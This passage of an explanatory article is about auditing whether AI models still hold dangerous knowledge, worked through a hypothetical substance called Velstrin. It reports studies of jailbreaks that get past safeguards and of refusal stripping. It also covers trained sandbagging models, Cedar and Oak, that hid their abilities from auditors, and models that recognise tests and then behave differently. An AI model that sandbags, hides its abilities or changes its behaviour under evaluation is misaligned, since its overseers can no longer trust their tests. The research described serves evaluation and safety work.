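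They also tested Claude 3.5 Haiku with its own safeguards, using mathematics problems reworded to sound dangerous. Some jailbreaks got an answer more than 99% of the time, but accuracy fell by up to 26%.

These experiments used models that are now old, and the loss has since shrunk. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models using five science benchmarks. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its original accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6 at maximum reasoning effort lost 7.7%. With the strongest jailbreak, Opus 4.6 lost about 2%. That jailbreak also got past Anthropic's external filter in 92–100% of tests, depending on the model.

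Nikolić and colleagues had found no such benefit from capability. Their largest Llama model, with 405 billion parameters, had about as high a jailbreak tax as the ones with 8 and 70 billion. The results may differ because the two studies used different jailbreaks. Of the 28 that Zhu and colleagues used, 19 disguised the text, and the stronger models were better at reading it. Some of the jailbreaks in the earlier study reworded the question instead, and if the rewording loses a number, even a very capable model cannot recover it.

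The loss also depends on the task. Averaged over all the Claude models, it was 12.0% on WMDP's biology questions, which mostly test recall, and 21.8% on a benchmark that needs much more reasoning. In a preliminary test on a longer, multi-step task, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training lost 40% on average under some of the jailbreaks. So jailbreaks may still impair a model's performance on long tasks, even if they barely affect its recall of facts. Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to count on any such loss when arguing that a model is safe.

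### A worked example with controls

Suppose a tester writes 200 multiple-choice questions about Velstrin, each with four options. The developer has trained the model to refuse the topic. The tester gets past the refusals on some questions, and the model answers 120 of the 200 and gets 36 right. This gives three different percentages:

- Compliance: 120 of 200, or 60%.
- Accuracy among answers: 36 of 120, or 30%.
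- Correct answers overall: 36 of 200, or 18%.

Reporting only the 60% would suggest that the model readily gives out knowledge of Velstrin. To find out whether it has any such knowledge, the tester needs two controls, the score expected from guessing and the same model's score with no safeguard. Both should cover the same 120 questions, because the questions that got past the safeguard may be easier or harder than the rest.

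| Who answers the 120 questions | Correct answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The model, after the bypass | 36 | 30% |
| A guesser | 30 expected | 25% |
| The model with no safeguard, if it knows Velstrin well | 96 | 80% |
| The model with no safeguard, if it knows very little | 36 | 30% |

The model did only slightly better than chance. Random guessing would get 36 or more right about one time in eight, so the result is weak evidence that the model knows anything about Velstrin. The model's 18% score can't be compared directly with the 25% expected from guessing, because the 18% counts every refusal as a wrong answer and a guesser never refuses.

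The last two rows lead to opposite conclusions from the same audit, although the safeguard failed on 60% of the questions in both. If the model scores 80% without the safeguard, the knowledge is in its weights and the jailbreak made most of the answers worse. The jailbreak tax is (80 − 30) / 80, or 62.5%, and a better jailbreak might recover much more. If the model scores 30% without the safeguard, the tax is zero, because the model had little knowledge for the jailbreak to degrade.

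A developer can run the control on a helpful-only model. An outside tester without access to one can still compare the score with the score expected from guessing, but should say that they couldn't run the helpful-only control.

### Two reports from 2026

In July 2026, researchers at the technology company Cisco got past the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini and obtained information about biological weapons, according to *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026), an article based on *Wall Street Journal* reporting. They needed no more than five turns of conversation, and their success rates were as high as 88%.

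The 88% success rate is good evidence that the safeguards failed, but it doesn't measure how much of the information was right. Constantin also reports that biology experts judged some responses "dangerously accurate", but that phrase seems to describe answers ChatGPT gave to some of the hundreds of users who asked it about poisons after an upgrade in the summer of 2025. Neither finding shows that 88% of attempts produced dangerously accurate answers.

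The BBC published the second report, *Chinese AI tool told researchers how to make bioweapons* (Vallance, 2026), in September. Mindgard, a company that tests the security of AI systems, had got two models from the Chinese developer Moonshot, Kimi K2.6 and K3 Swarm, to discuss how to make biological weapons and carry out assassinations. Its founder, Peter Garraghan, told Vallance that "once the jailbreak works it will talk about any topic".

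*Un AI chinezesc învață pe oricine să facă arme biologice* (Vlădescu, 2026), a Romanian account of the BBC's report, reports that Mindgard did not check whether the instructions would work. The company held that the models should never have entered into such a discussion. That is a reasonable standard for a safeguard, and Mindgard's finding is enough to show that the models failed it. But the BBC's headline goes further than the finding supports, because a model that gives false instructions has not told anybody how to make a weapon.

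Moonshot began an internal review and replied that the model generally had a high refusal rate for such requests in its own tests. Both companies could be right, because a model can refuse nearly every ordinary request and still comply with one particular jailbreak. Moonshot's reply and Mindgard's finding both concern which requests the model answers, and they don't settle what dangerous knowledge it contains.

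What the model knows matters more for Kimi, because Moonshot publishes its weights. Steph Guerra, who leads research on AI and biotechnology at RAND, an American research organisation, and her colleagues tested several models with published weights and found that removing the safeguards was cheap and fairly trivial. Someone who has downloaded such a model can do that instead of using Mindgard's jailbreak. The main uncertainty is whether the answers are correct, which Mindgard did not test.

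### From a correct answer to real help

Even a correct answer may not help anyone. *Guardrails Under Test*, a commentary from the Combating Terrorism Center at the US Military Academy at West Point, uses "uplift" to mean how much a response helps somebody achieve something that would have been impossible, slower or less certain without it. A confident but wrong answer gives no uplift, and neither does a correct one that the person could have found just as easily in a library.

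Guerra describes getting information from a model as one small step in the long process of carrying out an attack. The attacker would still have to obtain materials, then build, test and release the weapon, and could fail at any stage. She adds that the risk is very hard to test from beginning to end. Researchers can, however, test one part of it by asking people to do laboratory work with and without a model.

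*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of this kind. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no language models, and the other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the external filters that would normally block dangerous answers. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to work on five tasks that together model how to produce a virus from a known genetic sequence. They had no instructor, and the staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

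The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with language models completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). Nine successes are too few to rule out that the models helped. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data fit anything from a large drop in success to more than a doubling.

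Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates, of 18.8% without the models and 40.4% with them. They calculate that, at the low rate they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other measures suggest a modest benefit. In cell culture, 68.8% of the people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, though this difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. People with models also got further through the work. At 21 of the 22 steps tracked, a higher share of them completed the step. Hong and colleagues later pooled all the tasks, in an analysis they had not planned in advance, and estimated that a model raises success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4. The interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so it again included the possibility of no benefit.

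The trial also suggests why good answers may not lead to good results. The models often gave wrong sequences and reagents for the DNA task. A novice has little chance of noticing such mistakes, but an expert might correct them and find the same answer useful. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because some laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching than by reading. Many participants also made limited use of the models. For example, 40% of those with access never uploaded a picture of their work for a model to examine.

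Today's models may be able to help a novice more than these results suggest. Most of the models in the trial dated from the first half of 2025, and GPT-5 became available only in the last weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against using the trial as an estimate of the worst case. On the other hand, the participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials or combine the tasks into one project, so success would not have shown that they could carry out an attack.

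No randomised laboratory trial with 2026 models seems to have appeared by early October 2026. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) also studied novices, but on computer-based work. Ten people without a scientific background answered written and multiple-choice questions, and 47 with a scientific background and programming experience did longer coding tasks. Such a study is cheaper than a laboratory trial and can measure whether a model helps people reach correct answers, but not whether they could then do the work by hand.

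### What a correct answer proves about the weights

If a model gives the correct Velstrin recipe, and neither luck nor an outside source can explain it, the knowledge was in the weights, and a developer who claimed to have removed it was wrong. This holds whether the tester used an ordinary question or an elaborate jailbreak. It also holds whether or not anybody could make glue from the answer, so no laboratory trial is needed to disprove the claim.

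A tester can rule out luck most easily when the answer contains arbitrary details. Suppose a recipe has five settings, such as the curing temperature and the mixing time, and each has ten equally plausible values. A guesser would get all five right about once in 100,000 attempts. One correct answer to a question with four options is almost no evidence of knowledge, because a guesser would be right 25% of the time. The tester needs a score well above that over many questions.

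Repeated attempts can spoil this comparison. If the tester asks each four-option question ten times and counts it as known when any answer is right, random guessing will score about 94%. The tester should decide before grading which answer will count. Zhu and colleagues kept the best of ten ways of asking, but chose it once for a whole benchmark rather than for each question, which inflates the score far less.

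Ruling out an outside source takes more care, because even a model that never learned the recipe can repeat it from the prompt. In a Petri audit, an auditor that knows the recipe may accidentally put part of it into the conversation. A target with a real search tool may have found the recipe online.

The tester can first check whether the key details appear in the transcript before the target gives them. A stronger check is to give the conversation up to that point to a similar model that never learned about Velstrin. If that model also produces the right curing temperature, the conversation probably supplied it. If that model fails while the target repeatedly succeeds, the temperature probably came from the target's weights.

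Even if the model worked out part of the recipe from general chemistry, everything it needed to do so was still in the weights. A developer who claimed the model could not provide the recipe would be wrong.

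## What does it show when an audit finds nothing?

One correct recipe for Velstrin proves that somebody can get the recipe out of the model, provided luck and outside sources have been ruled out. A failed attempt shows only that one request, worded one way and sent once, did not bring the recipe out, so the next request may work even after a thousand have failed.

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) defines a model as having a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out. A prompt is not reasonable if it supplies the capability itself. For example, a tester may ask the model to translate like a professional, but may not paste in a French–English dictionary. Under this definition, one reasonable prompt that works is enough to show that the model has the capability, but a tester who wanted to show that the model lacks it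 would have to rule out every reasonable prompt, and nobody can try them all.

### What 300 clean trials show

Failed attempts can still limit how often a model leaks. Suppose a tester draws 300 requests at random from everything that users ask about Velstrin, and the model never gives the recipe. Let p be the leak rate, the share of such requests that would bring the recipe out. If the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no leak in n of them is

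(1 − p)ⁿ

A model that leaks 1% of the time has a 4.9% chance of getting through 300 trials without a leak, and a model that leaks more often has a lower chance. A tester who sees no leaks in 300 trials can therefore put the leak rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. As a rule of thumb, this upper limit is 3 divided by the number of trials, so 3,000 trials without a leak would put it at about 0.1%.

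This limit applies only to requests drawn in the same way as those tested, and it assumes that the trials are independent. If the 300 conversations are ten runs of each of 30 scenarios, and runs of the same scenario tend to end the same way, the effective number of trials is closer to 30 and the limit is about 10%. If the judge detects only half of all leaks, 300 clean transcripts put the leak rate below about 2%.

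More trials do not always help. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, prove a general result about what experiments can establish about a network. To establish a claim with an error probability of at most α, an experimenter needs on average at least

log(1/α) / D

trials. Here D measures how much one trial tells the experimenter about whether they are looking at the actual network or at the most similar network for which the claim is false. For a model that never leaks and one that leaks 1% of the time, D is about 0.01, and the formula gives about 298 trials. But if the two networks behave identically, D is zero and no number of trials is enough. He and colleagues built two small networks with different internal structures that gave the same outputs for the same inputs. Watching inputs and outputs gave no evidence about which was which, while recording one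 internal unit gave odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

If two models refuse every question about Velstrin in the same words but only one has the recipe, a tester can't find out which one by talking to them. The tester would learn no more from three million conversations than from 300.

### Why an attacker is not a random sample

Somebody determined to get the recipe can learn what has worked on other models, build on the attempts that got furthest and keep going, rather than choosing requests at random. Suppose 0.1% of ordinary requests leak the recipe. A tester who sent 300 of them would have about a 74% chance of seeing no leak, but a person who sent 3,000 would have a 95% chance of getting the recipe at least once.

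A model can also be easy to exploit even when its leak rate is tiny. If one unusual wording works every time but appears in only one in a million ordinary requests, a random sample will almost certainly miss it. An attacker who finds that wording once can reuse it and share it.

The auditor in a Petri audit adapts to the target's replies, so it resembles an attacker more than random sampling does. But because it adapts, its conversations don't support the 1% limit. A clean result shows only that this auditor found nothing in the turns it had, and a better auditor might find something.

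### How much a clean audit should change the odds

A developer who claims to have removed the recipe needs to know how likely the recipe is to still be in the weights. After an audit finds nothing, that probability depends on what it was before the audit and on the audit's power, the chance that the audit would find the recipe if it were there.

Suppose training removed the recipe from 100 models and only hid it in another 100. An audit with 30% power finds the recipe in 30 of the models that still contain it and misses it in 70. The 100 models without the recipe also pass, so 70 of the 170 models with a clean audit, or 41%, still contain it. With 95% power, the audit would miss the recipe in only five models, and the share would be 5 out of 105, or about 5%.

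In general, if h is the probability of hidden knowledge before the audit and w is the power,

P(hidden after a clean audit) = h(1 − w) / (h(1 − w) + 1 − h)

| Chance that the recipe is hidden, before the audit | After a clean audit with 30% power | After a clean audit with 95% power |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 41% | 5% |
| 90% | 86% | 31% |

The bottom row may be the right one for a model that has had only refusal training, because that training doesn't target the recipe itself. In that case, even if a very good audit finds nothing, there is still a 31% chance that the recipe is hidden in the model.

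Repeating a weak audit helps only if later attempts can succeed where earlier ones failed. If nine independent audits, each with 30% power, all find nothing, an even chance that the model contains the recipe falls to about 4%. But if the model contains the recipe and never gives it in answer to a chat question, nine audits made up of chat questions will all miss it.

The calculation also assumes that the audit never raises a false alarm. If it flags some models that have lost the recipe, fewer of them pass, and a clean result is weaker evidence that the recipe is gone. If it flags these models at the same rate as models that still have the recipe, its results are no evidence either way.

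Clean results do not reveal an audit's power. To measure it, testers have to run the audit on many models that they know are hiding something and count how many it catches. With a human reader's help, the audit that Treutlein and colleagues tested caught all three overt saboteurs. But an audit with only 37% power would catch three out of three about one time in 20. To show with 95% confidence that its power is at least 95%, an audit would have to catch 59 out of 59.

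### Models locked with a password

AuditBench measured how well auditors find hidden behaviours. To study hidden abilities, Greenblatt and colleagues trained capable models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. The researchers could use the password to confirm that a model still had the ability, which would seem absent to anyone who didn't know the password.

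They hid four abilities in this way: writing code, solving mathematics problems, explaining mistakes in code and answering multiple-choice questions on many subjects. They then fine-tuned the model, which an ordinary audit does not do, to try to recover each ability without the password.

On tasks that required long answers, fine-tuning on a single good example often recovered most of the hidden performance. The multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a single letter gives the model less to learn from than a full solution. Fine-tuning on examples from one subject usually recovered performance in other subjects too, even when each had its own password.

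Good examples are not always available, so the researchers also tried reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct answers. This recovered most of the ability to write code and explain mistakes. It worked less well for mathematics because the locked model produced too few correct answers to reward.

These results show that fine-tuning can be powerful for uncovering a hidden ability, at least when the hiding is simple. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that abilities hidden for other reasons may be harder to bring out. In a small experiment with artificial tasks, models that had learned to hide an ability from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples as models that learned to hide it later. The researchers made no special effort to protect their models against jailbreaks, so the study doesn't measure how often a conversation alone would uncover the ability.

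### An auditing game for sandbagging

In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute published a harder test in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). A red team trained two models to sandbag and three honest models as decoys. A blue team had to identify the sandbaggers and the tasks on which they were holding back. It could compare each model with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model it knew to be honest.

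One sandbagger, Cedar, was built from Llama 3.3 70B but imitated the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B on many tasks unless it received a password. Its mistakes looked genuine because it had learned to copy a real weak model. The other sandbagger, Oak, underperformed only on computer-security puzzles, and its "password" was a small difference in prompt formatting.

The red team also tried to provoke false alarms. It trained one honest model to use too many double negatives and another to switch languages while reasoning. The third honest model, Yew, was a copy of Llama 3.1 8B with extra layers that only made it look bigger. The blue team expected a model of that size to perform better and put the chance that it was sandbagging at 95%.

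The blue team first had 160 person-hours to study the five models without training them. It correctly suspected Oak but misclassified the other four, suspecting all three honest models and concluding that only Cedar should be deployed. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly.

| Approach | Result on the sandbaggers | Result on the honest models |
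|---|---|---|
| Reading transcripts | Found nothing suspicious in Cedar and raised some suspicion of Oak | Many false alarms |
| Changing the prompt | Barely improved Cedar, but improved Oak by 8 percentage points on the puzzles | Some improved as much as the sandbaggers |
| Deception probes, which look for signs of dishonesty in the model's internal activity | Correctly pointed to Cedar but failed on Oak | False alarms, some set off by double negatives |
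| Fine-tuning on one correct example of the task | Recovered the full performance of both | Some improved too |
| Training the model not to refuse | No improvement | No improvement |

Fine-tuning on one correct example worked best, but the blue team ran out of time to try it on Oak's puzzles. When the researchers tried it after the game, Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points. The password raised it by only 13 points, so much of the gain was probably ordinary improvement. The method is therefore better at bringing out hidden abilities than at proving that a model hid them. One honest model gained 10 points on difficult science questions, and the blue team continued to suspect it.

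The example also had to come from the right task. Fine-tuning Cedar on most tasks improved its performance on others, but fine-tuning Oak on other tasks did not improve its performance on the puzzles. A tester looking for one hidden recipe may face the same problem, because the most useful training example would be very close to the recipe.

The blue team had done better in a trial game with simpler models, where it caught one of two sandbaggers and raised no false alarms. How well an audit works therefore depends heavily on how a model hides its ability. The two games together involved only ten models and one blue team, so Taylor and colleagues could not estimate a general detection rate. They also note that the red team trained its models specifically to fool the testers, and that today's models probably could not hide their ability so well without such training.

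A developer could nevertheless produce a sandbagging model by accident. Taylor and colleagues point out that a shallow attempt to unlearn a dangerous capability might leave the capability in place and teach the model to underperform.

Test scores can sometimes reveal sandbagging. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) borrows an idea from tests for people who may be faking memory problems. A score well below chance suggests that the test-taker knows the right answers and is avoiding them. But when the researchers told small language models to underperform, the models tended to favour answers in a particular position instead of avoiding the correct ones. On a four-option test with the correct answers spread evenly across positions, a model that always picks the same position will score about 25%, the same as guessing.

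### When the model recognises the test

A model may behave well in an audit because it recognises the audit as a test. Researchers call the ability to distinguish tests from real use "evaluation awareness", a term that does not imply the model is conscious.

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) used software built on Petri to give four models opportunities to sabotage safety research, and found no sabotage. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 26.5% of cases without written reasoning and in 36.3% with it. For an early version of Claude Opus 4.5, the figures were 12.7% and 17.1%. The researchers acknowledge that a model inclined to sabotage their work might do so only when it was very confident that it wouldn't be caught.

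They separate two reasons a model might suspect it is being tested. One is a flaw in the environment, such as a simulated user who behaves oddly or a search tool that returns obviously fake results. Testers can often fix such flaws. The other is the task, since a request to help build a weapon may look like a test no matter how realistic the rest of the conversation is.

Counting how often a model mentions being tested underestimates evaluation awareness, because a model can recognise a test without saying so. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) therefore uses a different measure, the realism win rate. A judge model sees one transcript from an audit and one from real use, and has to decide which is which. The win rate is how often it mistakes the audit for real use, and would be 50% if the judge could not tell them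 apart.

### How far more realistic audits help

Petri 2.0 made two changes that reduced how often Claude models mentioned being tested. The classifier alone reduced such mentions by a median of 37.2%, compared with 21.7% for the rewritten scenarios. Anthropic also expected unspoken recognition of tests to fall, but had no concrete evidence of how much.

Kissane and colleagues gave the auditor real system prompts, tool descriptions and code to use in its scenarios. With these materials, the average realism win rate rose from 4.6% to 32.8% in audits that tested whether a model would cheat on programming tasks. In a more dramatic scenario, where the target could prevent its own shutdown, the win rate stayed near zero even with these materials. Rewriting the scenario raised it to 15.0%, and then adding the materials raised it to 19.3%.

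Ahlqvist and colleagues tried using more computing power for each of the auditor's moves. The auditor wrote four versions of each move, a copy of the target suggested how to make each version more realistic, and the copy then picked the most convincing one. A copy of the target also served as the judge for the realism win rate.

| Target | Realism win rate in an ordinary Petri audit | With the more realistic moves |
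|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |

All four models could still usually identify the audit. Greater realism also sometimes made the auditor drift away from the behaviour it was supposed to test, especially with GPT-5.5. In coding audits, Dish, the add-on that runs the target in its real software, helped only modestly on most models. For Opus 4.8, it raised the win rate from 2% to 3%.

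### Whether recognising a test changes the answer

If a model behaves the same way whether or not it recognises a test, its recognition matters little. The evidence is mixed. Kissane and colleagues found that more realistic audits did not significantly change how often Sonnet 4.5 cheated. But when Ahlqvist and colleagues made audits more realistic, scores for concerning behaviour rose for three of the four models and fell for GPT-5.5. Sonnet 4.6 refused obviously harmful requests in the ordinary audits but went along with harmful requests placed inside routine work. Those requests were subtler as well as more realistic, so the change cannot be attributed to evaluation awareness alone.

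Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) tested the effect more directly in *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*. They found patterns in the internal activity of three open models that appeared when the models wrote about being tested, and edited the weights to strengthen or weaken those patterns. When they made Qwen3 less likely to recognise a test, it carried out harmful tasks involving realistic data twice as often. Qwen3 could therefore look safer than it was in an audit that it recognised.

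When a task involved obviously fictional data, however, making the models more likely to recognise a test increased how often they carried out harmful requests. Some reasoned that the request was harmless because the website in it was fake. Abdelnabi and Salem saw no significant change on two sets of written requests that did not require tools, so the effect on questions about dangerous knowledge may be small.

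A real request for dangerous knowledge can also look like a test. Kissane and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.5 tended to mistake real conversations for tests when they contained harmful requests. If a model refuses to give the Velstrin recipe because it suspects a test, it may refuse a real user for the same reason. As Souly and colleagues argue, a test can still represent real use if the same tasks raise the same suspicion outside the test. This is less reassuring if an attacker can make the request look like ordinary work, because the model may then not suspect a test.

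### When repeated failure is good evidence

If many skilled testers try different methods and all fail, that is evidence that the recipe is hard to get. Suppose three teams use methods that found hidden recipes 60%, 50% and 50% of the time in tests, and the methods fail independently. All three would miss a hidden recipe only 10% of the time. Starting from even odds, three clean results would reduce the chance that the recipe is hidden to about 9%. The methods will rarely be fully independent, but different methods are less likely to share a blind spot than repeated runs of a single audit.

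An audit that finds nothing is also stronger evidence when the testers had more resources. If experts with months of time and generous funding cannot get a usable recipe from a company's chat service, a less skilled attacker probably can't either. If the company keeps the model's weights private, that may be enough protection, even if the recipe is still in the model.

That evidence can go out of date when somebody discovers a new jailbreak. It is also of little use for judging a model whose weights anyone can download. In the sandbagging game, Cedar still looked safe after 160 person-hours of work without training it, but fine-tuning it on a single correct example brought its hidden abilities back.

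## How can a tester tell hidden knowledge from removed knowledge?

Testers with more access to a model can undo more ways of hiding knowledge. The table lists four kinds of test, starting with the one that needs the least access.

| Test | Access needed | If the knowledge appears | If it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| New question formats and languages | Ordinary conversation | It is in the weights, unless a guess or the prompt supplied it | Another wording may still work |
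| A version of the model that does not refuse | The developer's help, or published weights | Refusals were hiding it | Something other than refusal may be hiding it |
| Reading internal activity | A view of the numbers the model computes | The model still computes it, unless the measuring tool learned it separately | The weights may hold it without showing it |
| Retraining | A copy of the weights that the tester may change | It was in the weights, unless the retraining taught it | This is the best evidence of removal, but not proof |

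A single test that clearly shows the model still has the knowledge is enough to disprove a claim of removal, so it makes sense to start with the tests that take the least effort. A developer needs the more demanding tests only if the model passes the first ones.

### Asking in a different way

Unlearning may stop a model from answering a question in the form its developer trained against, but not in other forms. Deeb and Roger cite earlier work in which changing the format of the questions recovered some information from a model that had supposedly forgotten the Harry Potter books. A tester with only chat access can turn a multiple-choice question into an open-ended one, put related material before it, or translate it.

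Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026), in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, extended WMDP along these lines. They compared several unlearning methods, including RMU, which scrambles a model's internal activity on the unwanted topic, and SimNPO, which trains the model to be less likely to produce the unwanted text. On direct biology questions, two unlearned versions of Llama 3 8B scored about the same, 25.0% with RMU and 26.1% with SimNPO. They then tried several stronger ways of getting answers and recorded each model's best result. The RMU version's score rose only to 28.1%, but the SimNPO version's rose to 60.1%, not far below the original model's 69.1%.

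The SimNPO version clearly still had much of the knowledge. The RMU result is harder to interpret because RMU had damaged the model. Its score fell from 60% to 40% on a broad test of general knowledge, and from 100% to 26% on 100 safe questions from neighbouring areas of biology. A model that can no longer handle biology at all will also fail questions about dangerous biology, whether or not its weights still contain that knowledge.

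Translation has a similar problem. If the original model scores 70% on questions about Velstrin in English and 45% in Romanian, a tester should compare an unlearned model's 30% in Romanian with the 45%.

New prompts can also produce false positives. Diamant and colleagues dropped one automated jailbreak from their tests because its prompts often contained clues or parts of the answer.

### When the test can be passed without the knowledge

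Guessing scores 25% on a four-option test, but a model can do much better without knowing the subject. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions. They also showed three language models the four options without the question, and the models still picked the right one 50–55% of the time. One of the three had a reported knowledge cutoff before WMDP came out, so it probably had not memorised the answers.

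All three models got the same 405 questions right from the answer options alone. O'Brien and colleagues removed those questions, which left 868, and the score of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 72.4% to 64.6%. Some of the removed questions may have tested real knowledge, because if only one of the four options is a true statement, a model that knows the subject can pick it without seeing the question.

A second version of the test, with 1,076 questions, hides the answer options from the model. The program calculates the probability the model assigns to each of the four answers as a reply to the question, adjusts for length, and counts the most probable as the model's choice. Llama 3.1 8B scored 46.3% on this version. Some of the drop from the first version probably comes from the harder format, since the model can no longer compare the options. Asking the model to write its own answer would remove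 the options, but then a person or a judge model would have to grade it.

These shortcuts can make a model appear to have hidden knowledge that it lacks. O'Brien and colleagues filtered the relevant biology out of one model's training text. The model still scored 39.9% on the full set of questions, compared with 34.7% on the 868 questions and about chance when it was not given the answer options. A tester who had only the 39.9% score might wrongly conclude that much of the knowledge had survived.

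A low score can also be misleading if the model is not used to multiple-choice tests. To check this, O'Brien and colleagues trained a filtered and an unfiltered model on nearly 99,000 extra multiple-choice documents. Both improved by only about two percentage points on the 868 questions, so unfamiliarity with the format did not explain the gap between them.

### Generating questions from a graph of facts

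Even a test without shortcuts covers only the facts that somebody thought to ask about. In *From Chaos to Clarity*, Jiang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) examined MUSE, a benchmark that tests whether models have unlearned a collection of news articles or books. They estimated that its questions covered 0.78% of the facts in the news articles and 7.11% of those in the books. They built a tool, LUCID, to write questions automatically for the rest.

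LUCID works in three stages:

1. A program turns the text into a graph of facts. Each fact links two things by a relation, such as "Harry Potter – attends – Hogwarts School". LUCID does this for the forget set and for the retain set, the text whose knowledge should stay.
2. It deletes from the first graph every fact that also appears in the second. For example, a news article in the forget set may mention that the Orkney Islands became part of Scotland in 1472. If the retain set says so too, the model is supposed to keep the date.
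3. A language model receives each remaining fact, along with the passage it came from, and writes questions and answers about it.

This produced 69,609 questions for the news articles and 111,855 for the books, about four per fact. Jiang and colleagues checked a sample by hand and found that 76% of the facts extracted from news and 61% of those from books were accurate. The answers matched the source text in 91% of cases for news and 84% for books. When the answer key is wrong, a model that gives the true answer will appear to have forgotten the fact.

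Without the second stage, LUCID would have asked 126,224 questions about the news articles. Removing the overlap cut the number of questions by 45%, but it cut the number of remembered facts detected by 71–73% when a reply had to contain every word of the expected answer. Most of the apparent failures therefore concerned things the models were allowed to know. Some questions about such things may remain, because LUCID only removes facts that match exactly.

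Jiang and colleagues report that LUCID found over a hundred times as many remembered facts as MUSE by the word-matching measure, and over a thousand times as many by a looser measure of meaning. Much of this difference comes from LUCID using roughly 700 times as many questions. On the news articles, before any unlearning, MUSE found 33 remembered answers with 100 questions (33%), while LUCID found 4,688 with 69,609, a lower rate (6.7%).

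The comparison before and after unlearning is more useful. The method that did best by word matching only reduced the number of correct answers from 4,688 to 3,702 (5.3% of the questions). The model may have forgotten very little, but this is uncertain because the study did not test a model that had never read the articles. If such a model also got 5.3% right from general knowledge, the unlearning would have been complete.

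Better coverage can show which facts a model still gives when asked and reduce the chance that a whole topic goes untested, but it can't show whether the model has lost the facts it doesn't give. For dangerous topics, a complete set of questions and answers would itself be dangerous, so a developer would have to keep it secret.

### Comparing with a version that doesn't refuse

Developers can keep a helpful-only version of a model, saved before refusal training. If the model's weights are published, outsiders can approximate that version by removing the model's tendency to refuse.

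The research organisation FAR.AI released software for this comparison, which Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, describe. It measures a model before and after stripping, using two figures. One is the compliance rate on openly dangerous requests. The other is accuracy on WMDP, whose questions are mostly harmless enough that models do not refuse them. The product of the two is a rough estimate of the model's "effective dangerous capabilities":

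effective dangerous capabilities = accuracy × compliance rate

The safety gap is this product after stripping minus the product before.

Dombrowski and colleagues tested Llama 3 models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters. Most of the original models complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests about biology, while versions stripped of their safeguards complied with up to 95%. Accuracy on WMDP's biology questions barely changed, which suggests that the safeguards had affected the models' willingness to answer but not their knowledge. Accuracy also rose with size, from about 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest. The gap in estimated dangerous capability between the stripped and original models therefore widened with size, while the estimate for most of the original models stayed below 0.05. A tester who examined only the original models would have missed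 the growth in capability.

The difference between a model's accuracy with and without a safeguard measures how much knowledge the safeguard was hiding. To judge whether the knowledge is present, a tester needs the accuracy without the safeguard, as an example with Velstrin shows.

| Model | Accuracy, four options | Compliance before → after stripping | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows Velstrin well | 80% | 4% → 95% | 0.73 |
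| Knows nothing about Velstrin | 25% | 4% → 95% | 0.23 |

The second model has a gap of 0.23 even though it has no knowledge to protect, because it guesses a quarter of the answers correctly. Accuracy can also overstate how much a model knows. The smallest Llama model scores 55% on the biology questions, but always choosing the longest answer would score 46%.

The product can also mislead because it combines compliance on one set of questions with accuracy on another. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that it will be too high if models are worse at answering dangerous questions than harmless ones. Removing refusals can also damage the model. In their tests, fine-tuning typically lowered the quality of answers to harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, while a second method, which edits the weights directly, left quality almost unchanged. FAR.AI's own summary, *A Toolkit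 for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, lists as a limitation that the toolkit has only these two methods.

If the stripped model scores well without shortcuts, the knowledge is there. A low score is good evidence that the knowledge is missing only if refusal was the main thing that could have hidden it. Training the sandbaggers Cedar and Oak not to refuse did not help, and unlearning may also hide knowledge by means other than refusal. If the developer made the helpful-only version before unlearning, its score reflects what the model knew then, so the developer must apply the same unlearning to it before testing.

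### Reading the model's internal activity

While a model processes text, it computes lists of numbers, called activations, at each layer. A tester who can read the activations may find an answer there that the model never writes. The usual tool is a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes activations as input. The tester could show the model true and false statements about Velstrin, train a probe on some of the statements to tell which are true, and test it on the rest.

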